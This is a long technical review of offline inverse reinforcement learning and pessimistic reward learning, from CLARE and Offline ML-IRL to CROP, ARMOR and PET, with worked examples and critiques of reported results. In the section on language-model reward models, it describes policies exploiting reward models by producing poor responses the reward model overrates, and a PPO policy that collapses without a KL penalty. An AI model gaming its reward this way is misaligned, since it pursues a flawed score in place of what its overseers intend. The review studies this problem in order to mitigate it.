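The reward and the penalty appear only as a sum in Offline ML-IRL's inner problem, so any two reward-penalty pairs with the same sum produce the same policy and fit the expert equally well. The inferred reward therefore depends on the penalty the designer chose.

Suppose an expert makes a single decision with no later consequences, taking a careful step 90 per cent of the time and lunging 10 per cent. Without a penalty, the learned reward for the step must exceed the reward for the lunge by log 9, or about 2.2, to reproduce these choices. If the program penalises the lunge by 2 because the model predicts it badly, the difference in reward has to be only 0.2. Both versions imitate the expert perfectly. But if someone later collects more data and switches the penalty off, the second reward produces the careful step only 55 per cent of the time.

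This penalty comes from the learner's lack of data, and the real expert never faced it. Fitting the reward with the penalty in place wrongly treats the penalty as part of the reason the expert avoided lunging. The inferred reward for lunging is then higher than the expert's choices imply.

When the expert makes a recovery that the dynamics model predicts badly, CLARE and Offline ML-IRL change its reward in opposite directions. CLARE's weights lower the reward, so the policy gives up the recovery. Offline ML-IRL has to raise the reward to explain why the expert would choose the recovery despite the penalty. This keeps more of the expert's behaviour, but the recovery's reward is too high once the penalty is removed.

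A strong penalty also weakens the reward update. Suppose a lunge and a step have the same reward, but the lunge has a penalty of 5. The policy then lunges about 0.7 per cent of the time instead of half the time, so the update lowers the lunge's reward about 75 times less. An action's learned reward may therefore stay high because the penalty made the policy rarely try it.

Removing the penalty safely therefore requires refitting the reward with the new model. This is possible because the expert recordings are still available, but CLARE's user could also recompute the weights and retrain. The reuse experiment partly tests how much this matters, because a new transition dataset brings new error estimates, but it kept a MOPO penalty. Training a policy in the real simulator on the finished reward alone, as Yue and colleagues did with CLARE's reward, would test what happens without a penalty.

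### Estimating what the expert believed

An expert's choices depend on what it expects to happen as well as on what it wants. Wei and colleagues therefore estimate the reward and the expert's own beliefs about the dynamics together, where Offline ML-IRL fits the dynamics first and then holds them fixed. Their approach is Bayesian, which means that it combines the evidence with a prior assumption about which answers are plausible. The prior here concerns how accurate the expert's beliefs are. The method maximises

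E_data[ log π(a|s) + w log T̂(s′|s,a) ],

where π is the best policy for the estimated reward in the believed dynamics T̂. The first term rewards an explanation of the expert's actions. The second rewards beliefs that match the recorded next states, and a large w expresses confidence that the expert understands the environment.

Without such a prior, a change in one estimate can offset a change in the other. With γ = 0.99, for example, if altered beliefs raise the expected next value after a lunge by 10, lowering the lunge's reward by 9.9 leaves every choice unchanged. An expert that lunges might enjoy lunging or might wrongly expect a lunge to end well, and it is impossible to tell which from its actions alone.

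Wei and colleagues found that a strong prior makes the policy cautious without any penalty. With w large, the believed dynamics must be accurate on the recordings. The cancellation in Offline ML-IRL's derivation then applies again and reduces the likelihood to

E_expert[ Σ_t γ^t r(s_t,a_t) ] − E[V(s_0)],

which is the expert's total reward in the real environment minus the total that the learner expects in the believed one. Offline ML-IRL can raise this difference only by changing the reward. The joint method can also change the dynamics. Since the recordings fix the dynamics where data exist, it lowers V(s_0) by making unrecorded actions turn out badly.

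In the walking robot example, if a competent expert knows what a lunge would do and never lunges, lunging probably earns a low reward or leads to a bad outcome. The method can use both explanations, and a policy trained on the result avoids lunges because they lead to falls in the believed dynamics.

RAMBO, an offline reinforcement learning algorithm that Rigter and colleagues published in 2022, reaches the same kind of model from a different starting point. It has a supplied reward and no expert. While the policy trains to raise its value, RAMBO trains the dynamics model to lower it, subject to still predicting the recordings well. Wei and colleagues use this update in the simpler of their two algorithms, RM-IRL, which minimises

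λ₁ E_rollouts[V(s′)] − λ₂ E_data[log T̂(s′|s,a)].

The first term worsens the next states in the policy's rollouts, and the second keeps the model close to the data. The other algorithm, BM-IRL, also makes the expert's actions lead to better states, as the full objective requires.

Methods that use worst-case dynamics don't need an uncertainty estimate, and Wei and colleagues report that RAMBO matched penalty-based methods with much less tuning. The balance between the two terms, set by λ₁, still matters. The RAMBO paper listed λ₁ as 0.0003, but its code mistakenly summed a loss over 256 samples instead of averaging it, so the effective value was 0.0768. Wei and colleagues settled on 0.01 and found that small values led to severe model exploitation.

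### Tests of the joint estimate

The prior's effect is clearest in a five-by-five grid, where an expert walks from the lower left corner to the goal in the upper right. Wei and colleagues recorded 100 walks and estimated how strongly the expert preferred each square, as probabilities that sum to 1. The true probability for the goal is 1.

| Method | Probability on the goal |
|---|---:|
| Dynamics fitted first, then the reward | 0.36 |
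| Joint estimate, w = 0.001 | 0.21 |
| Joint estimate, w = 0.5 | 0.43 |
| Joint estimate, w = 10 | 0.41 |

With a weak prior, the method did worse than the two-stage method, which fits the dynamics first. Its believed dynamics allowed diagonal moves, which the grid forbids, and these tended to point towards the goal. It therefore explained the expert's success partly by overly optimistic beliefs. The two-stage method also produced illegal moves, but in no particular direction. A stronger prior reduced the illegal moves and concentrated the reward near the goal, though more than half of the probability still fell on other squares.

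Wei and colleagues tested on Hopper, Half-Cheetah and Walker2d with ten expert trajectories, the same three types of transition data and five seeds. They report that their two algorithms outperformed the others in 6 of 9 settings and came very close to the best in 2 more. Offline ML-IRL clearly won the remaining one, Half-Cheetah with replay data. They suggest that the replay data cover the expert's behavior poorly there, so the worst-case model may have been too pessimistic. Penalties and worst-case dynamics can both fail this way, by treating everything the data don't cover as dangerous.

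BM-IRL scored higher than RM-IRL in 7 of the 9 settings but trained less steadily, alternating between near-optimal and mediocre periods. An offline user cannot tell in which kind of period a run has stopped. Wei and colleagues took the scores for Offline ML-IRL, CLARE and the imitation methods from Zeng and colleagues' paper rather than rerunning them, so their comparison adds no new evidence about CLARE. The two groups also share several members.

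### How separate the caution can be

Kang argues in the 2026 lecture note that conservatism is "orthogonal to the underlying estimator", so a designer could add it to any of the inverse methods the note covers. Kang makes this point about Offline ML-IRL and likens its penalty to CQL's, although the algorithm penalises model uncertainty rather than lowering values directly.

Offline ML-IRL could use MOReL's cutoff or COMBO's value penalty in its inner problem without changing the form of the reward update, but the estimated reward would change. Any caution applied during reward inference alters the policy being compared with the expert, and the learned reward has to compensate. The joint method's trade-off between reward and beliefs is another example, because a reward fitted alongside pessimistic dynamics can be wrong once better data correct those dynamics. BiCQL-ML deliberately builds its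 value penalty into the reward.

Unlike with CLARE, a user can inspect a separate penalty, change its strength and see which behaviour depends on it. But CLARE needs error estimates only at recorded state-action pairs, while MOPO's penalty needs them wherever the policy goes in the model. In the earlier tests, the estimates there were less reliable on Half-Cheetah, though not on Hopper. Methods that use worst-case dynamics don't need the estimates, but their model keeps changing during training.

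A cleaner separation would infer the reward with no caution at all and add the penalty only when training the final policy. Kang describes a method, GLADIUS, that would allow this. It fits values directly to the expert's choices and the recorded next states, without a dynamics model or repeated policy training, and then computes the reward as

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s′)].

No policy is run in a learned model during this step, so no policy can exploit the model and no penalty is needed. The method requires the true reward of one action in every state, which a designer may not know for a walking robot. It also recovers rewards only for state-action pairs that the expert data cover, so only the penalty on the final policy would discourage a lunge that no expert made.

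## Lowering a reward model that is fitted to labels or preferences

CLARE's loss has no labels, so only the regulariser limits how far the reward can fall on model rollouts. When the data include scores or human comparisons, lowering the reward too far on a recorded example increases the fitting error, and training to reduce that error raises the reward again. The term that lowers the reward then has its full effect only where data are scarce. Researchers have used these opposing terms in robot control, protein and materials design, and language model training.

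### CROP penalises random actions

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *CROP*, which they revised in 2026, work with ordinary offline reinforcement learning, where every recorded step has a reward R(s,a). They train a reward network r̂ to minimise

E_data[ (r̂(s,a) − R(s,a))² + β × average of r̂(s,ā) over random actions ā ].

The squared error fits the reward model to the recorded rewards. The second term, weighted by the constant β, lowers the predicted reward of actions drawn uniformly at random in the recorded states.

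The effect on each action follows from a derivative if the reward is a table. As in CQL, π_b(a|s) is an action's share of the recordings in state s, and μ is here its probability under a uniform draw. The action then contributes

π_b(r̂ − R)² + βμr̂

to the loss in that state. Setting the derivative 2π_b(r̂ − R) + βμ to zero gives

r̂ = R − βμ / (2π_b).

Li and colleagues print this correction without the 2, which amounts to absorbing it into β.

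In the earlier CQL example, 80 per cent of the recorded steps were long, 20 per cent were short and none were lunges. With β at 0.3, CROP lowers the long step's reward by about 0.06 and the short step's by 0.25. CQL's value penalty contains the same ratio μ/π_b, so CROP in effect moves that penalty into the reward.

The correction depends on an action's share of the recorded actions in its state, but not on how often the state occurs. If a state appears only once in the data, its single recorded action has a share of 1 and receives the smallest possible penalty, even though the dynamics model has only one example to learn from.

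For the lunge, π_b is zero, so only the term βμr̂ remains and the reward can fall without limit, as CQL's value does. In a continuous space this affects almost every action. Li and colleagues found that some predictions fell towards minus infinity and made training unstable.

They fixed this with a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and rescaled the result to lie between the lowest and highest recorded rewards. In the tabular case, each action now gets the formula's value or the lowest recorded reward, whichever is higher.

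This floor can be too high. If all the recordings come from a good walker, even the worst recorded step may have a decent reward, and the lunge cannot score below it. Li and colleagues describe an infinite β as a kind of imitation learning, in which the policy picks the most common recorded action. With the floor, a very large β instead gives every action the lowest recorded reward, so the policy has no reason to prefer any of them.

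### What CROP's penalty leaves out

CLARE and COMBO lower the scores of whatever the current policy does in the dynamics model. CROP instead trains its reward once, before policy training, and applies the penalty only in recorded states. A state that only the dynamics model generates has neither a label nor a direct penalty, and if its reward is too high, no later update corrects it.

CROP's simpler procedure saves time. On three medium datasets, it took about 27 hours on average, compared with 36 for RAMBO, which keeps changing its dynamics model during policy training.

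Li and colleagues prove that a large enough β makes the estimated values too low on average. They also claim that values fall more for rare actions than for common ones, but their proof doesn't establish this. The ordering holds for the reward correction on a single step. But values include penalties summed over the whole future, so the value of a common action can fall more if that action leads to postures where the policy keeps taking rare ones.

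On 12 D4RL datasets, CROP averaged 78.6 over five seeds. Among other model-based methods, PMDB averaged 79.9, Count-MORL 78.8, COMBO 68.9 and RAMBO 65.7, according to their own papers. CROP had the highest score only on Walker2d with medium data, but it came within 10 per cent of the best score on 11 of the 12 datasets.

The conservative reward probably doesn't explain all of these results. Three of the datasets come from a random controller. If that controller chose all actions about equally often, μ/π_b would be close to 1 everywhere. With the β of 0.01 used for these datasets, the correction would then be about 0.005 for every action, which would barely change how the actions rank. Yet CROP scored 31.8 on Hopper with random data, compared with 7.0 for COMBO.

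Li and colleagues attribute most of the performance to the conservative reward, but their ablations don't establish this because they describe no D4RL run with β set to zero. Averaging the reward over an ensemble, instead of using one randomly chosen member, raised the mean score from 77.2 to 78.6. The mean score was 76.7 with 5 random actions per state in the penalty, 78.6 with 10 and 78.4 with 50. They chose β and the rollout length separately for each dataset, and they leave choosing settings without online evaluation to future work.

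### Searching for inputs that the model overrates

A policy would not exploit most random actions. In *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021) search directly for inputs whose scores the model overestimates. Their problem has no policy and no time steps. The data contain designs x with measured scores y, such as DNA sequences and how strongly they bind to a protein. The goal is to propose a better design without testing any during the search.

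A simple method fits a network f̂ to the scores and then uses gradient ascent, which repeatedly changes a design in the direction that raises f̂ fastest. This tends to end at a design that the network overrates. To counter it, Trabucco and colleagues minimise

½ E_data[(f̂(x) − y)²] + α { E_ascent[f̂(x)] − E_data[f̂(x)] }.

E_ascent is the average over the designs reached by taking 50 steps of gradient ascent from recorded designs. The loss has the same form as COMBO's, but uses measured scores instead of value backups and gradient ascent instead of model rollouts. Training repeats the gradient ascent as the network changes, so the penalty applies to the network's current errors.

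A one-dimensional example shows how the terms compete. Let x be the length of a robot's step, and let the true score be 2x − x², which peaks at 1 when x is 1. The recordings contain x = 0, with a score of 0, and x = 1, with a score of 1. The model is a straight line, and f̂(x) = x fits both recordings exactly. Suppose gradient ascent moves each design by a distance equal to the line's slope. The slope is 1, so the designs move from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2. At x = 2, the line predicts a score of 2, but the true score is 0.

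In the first training step, with α = 0.25 and a learning rate of 0.4, the fitting error is zero and has no effect. The designs found by the search are longer than the recorded ones by 1 on average, so the penalty lowers the slope by 0.4 × 0.25 × 1 = 0.1. The prediction drops from 2 to 1.8 at x = 2 and from 1 to 0.9 at x = 1. The line now misses the second recording, so in the next step the fitting error counteracts the penalty.

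The two forces balance at f̂(x) = 0.5x + 0.25. The search now moves designs by only 0.5, to x = 0.5 and x = 1.5. The line predicts 0.5 and 1.0 for them, and both have a true score of 0.75. The predictions are therefore correct on average, but the line still overrates x = 1.5. A search from the best recorded design, x = 1, ends there and scores 0.75, which is much better than the 0 it would score without the penalty but worse than the design it started from.

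Trabucco and colleagues prove a guarantee with the same limit. For a large enough α, and under assumptions about the functions' smoothness, the average prediction over the designs that the search finds is no higher than their true average, but the prediction for a single design can still be too high.

### Results on design tasks

Trabucco and colleagues choose a limit τ on how far the average prediction for searched designs may exceed the average for recorded ones, and training automatically adjusts α to stay within it. They rescaled all scores to a common range, then used one value of τ for all continuous tasks and another for all discrete ones. An offline user can copy this procedure, but not CLARE's, which uses true scores to choose the uncertainty bar. They report that a higher τ made the search more stable, which is puzzling because a higher τ permits more optimism.

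The experiments covered seven tasks with eight trials each. Each method proposed 128 designs and was scored on its best one. Conservative models reached a normalised average of 0.985, compared with 0.852 for the next best method, gradient ascent on the average of several ordinary networks. Conservative models were also the only method to beat the best recorded design on every task.

The gains came mainly from continuous tasks with many dimensions, such as choosing the 5,126 weights of a controller for the Hopper robot. On the three discrete tasks, ordinary gradient ascent did about as well as the conservative model. On one of these, a DNA-binding task, gradient ascent scored 0.977 and the conservative model scored 0.945.

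Counting only the best of 128 designs also hides many poor ones. On the Hopper controller task, the median proposal scored 0.375, while the best recorded controller scored 1.0. The best score is less useful to someone who has to put a single policy on a robot than to a laboratory that can test 128 proteins and discard the failures.

### The reward that makes the policy look worst

The downward push also has a worst-case interpretation. For a fixed policy π, consider the reward that solves

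min over r { E_π[r] − E_ref[r] + β × fitting error of r },

where E_ref is the average reward of a reference policy. Among the rewards that fit the data reasonably well, the solution is the one under which π looks worst compared with the reference. Each update lowers the reward on what π does and raises it on what the reference does, as far as the labels allow. A policy that still looks good under this reward is likely to be good under the true one, provided the true reward also fits the data.

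If the regulariser replaces the fitting error and the expert is the reference, the formula becomes the ordinary maximum-entropy reward update. Inverse learning therefore also optimises for the worst-case reward, but without labels the data rule out very few rewards, and a policy is safe under all the remaining ones only if it matches the expert. Labels rule out more rewards, so the policy can safely depart from the reference wherever the data show that doing so increases reward.

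Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, extend this approach to errors in the dynamics. Their algorithm, ARMOR, solves

max over π, min over M { J_M(π) − J_M(π_ref) }.

M is a model of the environment's dynamics and rewards, and J_M is a policy's total discounted reward in M. The minimum is over all models whose fit to the recorded transitions and rewards is within a set margin of the best fit.

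The resulting policy is never worse than the reference if the true environment is among the models considered. The reference is one of the available policies, and its difference from itself is zero in every model, so the best policy's worst-case difference is at least zero. Its difference in the true environment is then also at least zero. COMBO guarantees safe improvement only over the policy that collected the data, but here the reference can be any policy.

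Bhardwaj and colleagues illustrate this with a row of five cells. The agent starts in the middle, and the reward is 0.1 at the left end and 1 at the right end. The data contain only moves to the left, so they are consistent with any reward from 0 to 1 at the right end. The reference policy always goes right. A learner that maximises its own worst-case reward goes left, because 0.1 is certain and the right end might give 0. ARMOR compares its reward with the reference policy's, and goes right because that always matches the reference, whereas going left could earn 0.9 less.

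ARMOR would also go right if the reward at the right end were 0, because a reward of 1 there is consistent with the data. In unfamiliar states, ARMOR is cautious by copying the reference policy, so that policy has to be good there. Bhardwaj and colleagues accept this and argue that the reference policy defines the goal of learning instead of being just another setting.

### ARMOR in practice

The practical version trains one model, two value functions and a policy together. The model and value functions learn to make the policy look worse than the reference while still fitting the data, and the policy learns to reduce this difference. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that if the model no longer has to fit the data, the algorithm simply imitates the reference on model-generated states. The same limit connects the worst-case formula with inverse learning.

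ARMOR can run as an ordinary offline method when the reference is a behavioural clone of the recorded data. On the nine D4RL walking and running datasets that Bhardwaj and colleagues used, the published scores average 87.6 for ARMOR, 95.2 for CROP, 83.7 for RAMBO and 82.0 for COMBO. These figures come from different papers with different tuning, so small gaps mean little. They still show that a single model can compete with methods that use several.

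A second test used a reference cloned from expert data, while the training data came from weaker or different behaviour. ARMOR was no worse than the reference on all 14 datasets and clearly better on 5. "No worse" was a lenient standard, because it required only that the confidence intervals overlap.

The guarantee assumes that training finds the worst model that fits the data. Bhardwaj and colleagues warn that the guarantee fails if the search for that model is too weak, which can easily happen with neural networks. They also prove that running ARMOR again with its own output as the reference brings no further improvement.

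### Reward models for language models

Language models learn from a different kind of label. A person, or a program standing in for one, sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. A reward model r(x,a) scores response a to prompt x, and the usual assumption is that response a₁ beats a₂ with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x,a₁) − r(x,a₂)])).

The comparisons reveal only differences between rewards, so a pessimistic method has to lower a response's reward relative to another response.

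Text generation needs no learned dynamics model, because the next state is exactly the existing text plus the word the language model just wrote. The language model can therefore generate any number of real responses, and only the reward can be wrong on unfamiliar ones. In a robot's rollouts, the learned dynamics model can also produce impossible postures.

A policy can still exploit the reward model by writing poor responses that the reward model overrates. The standard defence is to penalise the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's responses have moved from those of a reference policy. This penalty discourages all such movement, even towards responses that the reward model scores accurately.

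*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) adds worst-case reasoning to this penalty. It looks for the policy with the highest value of

min over r { η E[ r(x,a¹) − r(x,a⁰) − β KL ] + prediction loss of r },

where a¹ comes from the policy, a⁰ comes from a baseline policy and η sets the strength of the pessimism. The prediction loss measures how badly the reward explains the recorded comparisons.

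Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, argue that pessimism in the reward makes the KL penalty unnecessary. Their method, PET, starts from an ordinary reward model and fine-tunes it to minimise

E_best-of-n[r] − E_ref[r] + β × prediction loss of r.

The best-of-n policy generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. No other rule for choosing among the same n responses can achieve a higher reward, so the policy stays up to date with the reward model without training. Each update to the reward model lowers the reward of the chosen response, raises the reward of a reference response and corrects any damage to the model's fit to the labels or preferences.

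The more weight the comparisons have, the less the downward push changes the fitted rewards. Suppose people preferred response A to response B in 90 per cent of comparisons, the policy always gives A and the reference always gives B. The ordinary fit puts A's reward log 9, or about 2.20, above B's. If the comparisons together have 10 times the weight of the downward push, the predicted preference for A falls to 80 per cent and the difference in reward to about 1.39. If they have 100 times the weight, the prediction is 89 per cent and the difference is about 2.09. If nobody compared a response with anything, its reward in a tabular reward model would fall without limit, as for unseen actions in CROP. Xu and colleagues assume bounded rewards in their theory. In practice, they fine-tune for a single pass over the data with a very small learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁸.

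### Training without the KL penalty

Xu and colleagues tested PET on summarising online posts, using models with about a billion parameters. They trained policies with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on the ordinary and the pessimistic reward models. A larger language model judged whether each summary was better than one written by a person.

| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | KL divergence | Win rate without KL penalty | KL divergence |
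|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without the KL penalty, the policy trained on the ordinary reward collapsed, while the one trained on the pessimistic reward did well despite moving far from the reference. This is strong evidence that PET removed errors that PPO would otherwise have exploited. But PET led the standard method, an ordinary reward with a KL penalty, by only 0.6 percentage points. In a direct comparison, the judge preferred PET's summaries to the standard method's 57.2% of the time. Combining the pessimistic reward with the KL penalty worked worse than using either alone.

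PET also helped when the final policy picked the best of n summaries. It raised the win rate from 28.4 to 38.2 per cent with 16 samples, but only from 34.2 to 36.8 per cent with 128. The ordinary reward model's win rate also rose as n grew, so this test shows no sign that choosing among more samples led to exploitation.

A second task was to write positive continuations of film reviews. The program that labelled the training comparisons also scored the results, so the true reward was known. PET with PPO scored 98.3, compared with 91.8 for PPO with a KL penalty. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, was the best competitor at 95.0. When Xu and colleagues added a second random seed, PET's average fell to 96.1, with a standard error of 2.2, so its lead over DPO is uncertain.

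RPO, the method from *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, scored 93.5 on reviews and won 34.0 per cent of the summary comparisons. DPO did better on both tasks, winning 38.8 per cent on summaries. Xu and colleagues blame the KL penalty for making such methods too cautious. However, DPO relies on the same kind of penalty, and they ran RPO themselves as a competitor to their own method.

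PET's theoretical guarantee doesn't cover its most striking result, which is that PPO succeeds without a KL penalty. Xu and colleagues prove that the learned best-of-n policy performs nearly as well as any other best-of-n policy that the data cover, if the reward network can represent the true reward. Choosing the best of 64 samples can make any response at most 64 times as likely, which limits the KL divergence from the sampling policy to log 64, or about 4.2. The policy trained with PPO and no penalty reached a KL divergence of 114, measured from a less random version of the same model. PET never trained its reward network against a policy that far away, so its success with PPO depends on how the network generalised.

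## What the learned reward encodes and where it misleads

CLARE's reward combines what the expert prefers, where recordings exist, and where the dynamics model is accurate, and a user who has only the finished reward cannot separate the three. It therefore doesn't fit Yue and colleagues' description of a learned reward as "a succinct representation of an expert's intention", which they suggest using to describe tasks and to transfer skills.

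### Three influences on one score

In CLARE's tabular reward, (t − p)/(2m), the expert's preferences affect the target frequency t. Model accuracy also affects t, because the weights β change the target according to the estimated error. Coverage affects the reward through the mix m and through the flat reward of −1 for every pair that occurs only in rollouts.

Two very different experts can therefore produce the same reward. In the four-pair example, the expert spends 30 per cent of the time recovering from stumbles, but the model predicts recoveries badly, so CLARE sets their target frequency to zero and their reward falls to −0.40. Suppose instead that the expert never recovers, and that CLARE gives zero weight to the recorded recoveries, which all come from the mediocre controller. The target frequency is again zero, so if the frequencies in the recordings and the rollouts are unchanged,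 the reward is also −0.40.

The mixture does little harm when the user trains a policy for the same robot with the same data and model, because that policy should avoid movements the model predicts badly, whatever the expert thinks of them. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, classify CLARE as occupancy matching, which seeks the policy that best reproduces the recorded behaviour. They argue that imitation is strictly easier than recovering a reward. The expert's choices reveal how much better one action is than another in the same state, which is enough for imitation. Recovering the reward also requires knowing how much of that advantage comes immediately and how much comes later. CLARE doesn't fit its reward to the recursion that connects the immediate and later parts.

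The mixture does matter when someone uses the reward to infer what the expert wants. A standard problem in economics is to infer a manager's costs from records of when the manager replaced bus engines. Replacements are rare, so a dynamics model has few examples of what follows them. If the model's estimated error for replacements were high enough, CLARE's weights would lower their reward, and the manager would appear to dislike replacing engines more than the records imply. An economist who used this reward to predict the effect of cheaper engines would get the wrong answer. Kang and colleagues describe such "what if" simulations as a main use of inferred rewards, so they judge methods by how precisely each one recovers the reward.

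### Good new behaviour scores like bad behaviour

Low rewards away from the recordings can leave an agent without guidance as soon as it starts somewhere new. Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed this in *BC-IRL* with a task in which a point has five steps to reach the centre of a plane. They gave several learning methods the same four demonstrations. AIRL, a maximum-entropy method, learned an X-shaped reward that was high along the four demonstrated paths and low everywhere else.

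They then used each reward to train a new policy from starting points that the demonstrations didn't cover. With f-IRL, another maximum-entropy method, the average squared distance from the goal was 0.08 from familiar starting points and 1.04 from new ones. AIRL's rose from 0.08 to 0.53, but this is weaker evidence because the standard error was 0.78 over three runs. With three times as much training, AIRL's policy reached the centre from the new starting points. The low rewards around the X made the goal hard to find but didn't lead the agent away from it.

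These methods had no conservative weights and no learned dynamics model, so the problem came from the ordinary comparison between expert and policy. CLARE makes the same comparison, and its weights on recorded pairs cannot correct the problem.

Positive-unlabelled learning is a partial remedy. It treats the expert data as known successes and all other data as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures. *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) applied the idea to learned rewards. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (Zolna, Novikov and colleagues, 2020) uses it in ORIL, one of the two methods that CAMERON outperformed.

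ORIL's reward R(s) lies between 0 and 1 and estimates how likely it is that a state belongs to a successful attempt. If labelled failures were available, the loss would be

η E_expert[−log R(s)] + (1 − η) E_failures[−log(1 − R(s))],

where η is the share of successes. There are no labelled failures, but the unlabelled data consist of a share η of successes and a share 1 − η of failures. Subtracting the successes from the mixture leaves the failures:

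(1 − η) E_failures[−log(1 − R)] = E_unlabelled[−log(1 − R)] − η E_expert[−log(1 − R)].

The corrected loss is therefore

η E_expert[−log R] + E_unlabelled[−log(1 − R)] − η E_expert[−log(1 − R)].

The last term cancels the penalty that successes in the unlabelled data would otherwise receive. In the tabular case, the best reward for a state is ηe/u, where e is its frequency in the expert data and u is its frequency in the unlabelled data. Treating all the unlabelled data as failures, with equal weight on the two datasets, gives e/(e + u) instead. Suppose the expert always walks, while half the unlabelled states show the same walking and half show falls. Walking scores 0.67 without the correction and 1 with it, and falling scores 0 in both cases.

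The correction doesn't help with behaviour that is entirely new. If the unlabelled data contain a recovery that the expert never made, e is zero and so is the reward, with or without the correction. The formula assumes that successes in the unlabelled data look like the expert's successes. The correction can help a new recovery only if the network treats it as similar to something the expert did.

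The share η is also hard to choose. Zolna and colleagues set it to 0.5 throughout. In the four-pair example, recoveries make up 30 per cent of the expert data but only 10 per cent of the rollouts. Setting η to 0.5 implies that recoveries make up at least 15 per cent of the rollouts. Because the actual share is lower, the loss could fall without limit as the reward for recoveries approached 1. Any η above one third has this problem. ORIL's unlabelled data are fixed, so a single value of η can be right for them, but in CLARE the share of good rollouts changes as the policy improves.

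Szot and colleagues' method, BC-IRL, avoids the comparison between expert and policy data. It takes a policy training step on the current reward, then measures how far the new policy's actions are from the expert's in the recorded states. By differentiating through the training step, it finds the change in reward that would have brought the actions closer. This update does not lower a state's reward merely because the policy visited it. On the point task, the squared distance from the goal was 0.04 when the policy started from new points.

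BC-IRL and AIRL also learned rewards for a robot arm that had to reach a target, using 100 demonstrations with targets inside a 20-centimetre cube. Within that cube, new policies trained on the rewards succeeded 100 per cent of the time for BC-IRL and 96 per cent for AIRL. When the targets were spread over a 55-centimetre cube, success fell to 76 per cent for BC-IRL and 34 per cent for AIRL.

BC-IRL explores the real environment while it learns the reward, so it cannot be used directly offline. Szot and colleagues suggest replacing the environment with a learned dynamics model in future work, but the policy could then exploit the model's errors. BC-IRL must also differentiate the policy update with respect to the reward, so it cannot use soft actor-critic, which CLARE uses.

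### A reward that detects the model

CLARE's reward update compares recorded states with generated ones, which can differ in ways unrelated to walking. The dynamics model samples each next state from a Gaussian, so the generated joint angles contain small random errors that a deterministic simulator doesn't produce. A reward network can lower its loss by detecting these errors instead of learning which movements are bad.

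In an extreme case, all the recordings come from the expert, and the network detects the model's random errors perfectly but learns nothing else. The training data is an equal mix of recorded samples, labeled 1, and generated samples, labeled −1. In five-step rollouts, one state in five is a recorded starting state and so is free of these errors. States with errors then score −1, and states without them score (1 − 0.2)/(1 + 0.2), or about 0.67. After the first step of a rollout, the policy receives −1 whatever it does, so the reward does not favor walking over falling. On the real robot, no state contains the model's errors, so walking and falling both score about 0.67.

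Milder detection of model errors could even help during offline training, because a reward that penalizes these errors would probably keep the policy near states the model predicts well. However, this effect would hold only inside the model, and it would give no information about what the expert wanted.

In CLARE's reward-transfer test, a new policy learned from the reward in the real simulator, so the reward must encode more than whether data came from the learned model. That distinction could still affect the reward in part, and the test used joint angles and speeds. Generated camera images are likely to give a network many more signs of the model to detect, such as blurred edges.

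To test for this problem, a user can have the dynamics model predict the next state from a recorded state and the expert's action, then pair the prediction with the expert's next action. If the prediction is accurate, this pair should receive a reward close to that of the recorded next state with the same action. A large drop suggests that the reward depends on features that distinguish predicted states from recorded ones. One possible remedy is to use the predicted pairs as the expert examples in the reward update, so that they contain the same kind of random errors as the model rollouts. This would work only where the one-step predictions are good, since otherwise it would teach the network to reward the model's mistakes.

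### When the dynamics change

A learned reward can also fail when the dynamics change, as with a heavier robot or a slippery floor. CLARE's weights reflect where the old model was accurate, which may be irrelevant under the new physics. Removing the weights wouldn't be enough to make the reward transfer, because recordings from one environment leave a potential term in the reward undetermined, and that term's effect cancels only under the original dynamics.

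An error in the assumed dynamics also changes the inferred reward, because the reward has to compensate for the model's wrong predictions. If the model underestimates how often a lunge ends in a fall, the method accounts for the expert's caution by inferring too low a reward for lunging. If the user later corrects the model but keeps that reward, the policy will avoid lunges because of both the low reward and the risk of falling.

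Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, the AIRL of the earlier tests, was designed to learn a reward that survives changes in the dynamics. Kang's lecture note sets out when it can. AIRL gives each transition the score

f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

where g is the reward it hopes to transfer and h is meant to absorb the potential. It trains a classifier to distinguish expert transitions from the policy's, using f − log π(a|s) as the log-odds that a transition came from the expert. Suppose training reaches the point where the policy matches the expert and the best classifier can only guess. The log-odds are then zero, so f equals the log of the expert's action probability, which is Q(s,a) − V(s).

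If the true reward depends only on the state and the dynamics are deterministic, Q(s,a) − V(s) is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s). This has the same form as AIRL's score. Writing Δ for h − V and subtracting one expression from the other gives

g(s) − r(s) = Δ(s) − γΔ(s′).

The left side doesn't depend on the action. If two actions lead from s to different next states, Δ must be the same at both. When enough states share a predecessor, these equalities link every state, so Δ is a constant c and g is the true reward plus (1 − γ)c. If the task never ends, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is best.

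Each condition in this argument is necessary. CLARE's reward depends on the action, which brings back the whole ambiguity. Random transitions also break the argument, and CLARE's dynamics model generates them even when the real simulator is deterministic. Kang notes that a later version of AIRL replaces the sampled next state with an average from a learned model. This makes the formula fit random dynamics but doesn't by itself identify the reward. The argument also assumes that the transitions cover every relevant state. Szot and colleagues transferred only g in their AIRL tests, as the theory recommends, and g still failed on distant targets.

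Demonstrations under different dynamics can resolve the ambiguity, but some combinations of dynamics are much more informative than others. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) lets the learner choose the environment for the expert's next demonstration. For each available environment, the method calculates how strongly the best policy would respond to a small change in each component of the reward. If the policy wouldn't respond at all, no number of demonstrations there can reveal that component. The algorithm first requests demonstrations in every environment, then repeatedly picks the environment that would reveal most about the most uncertain components.

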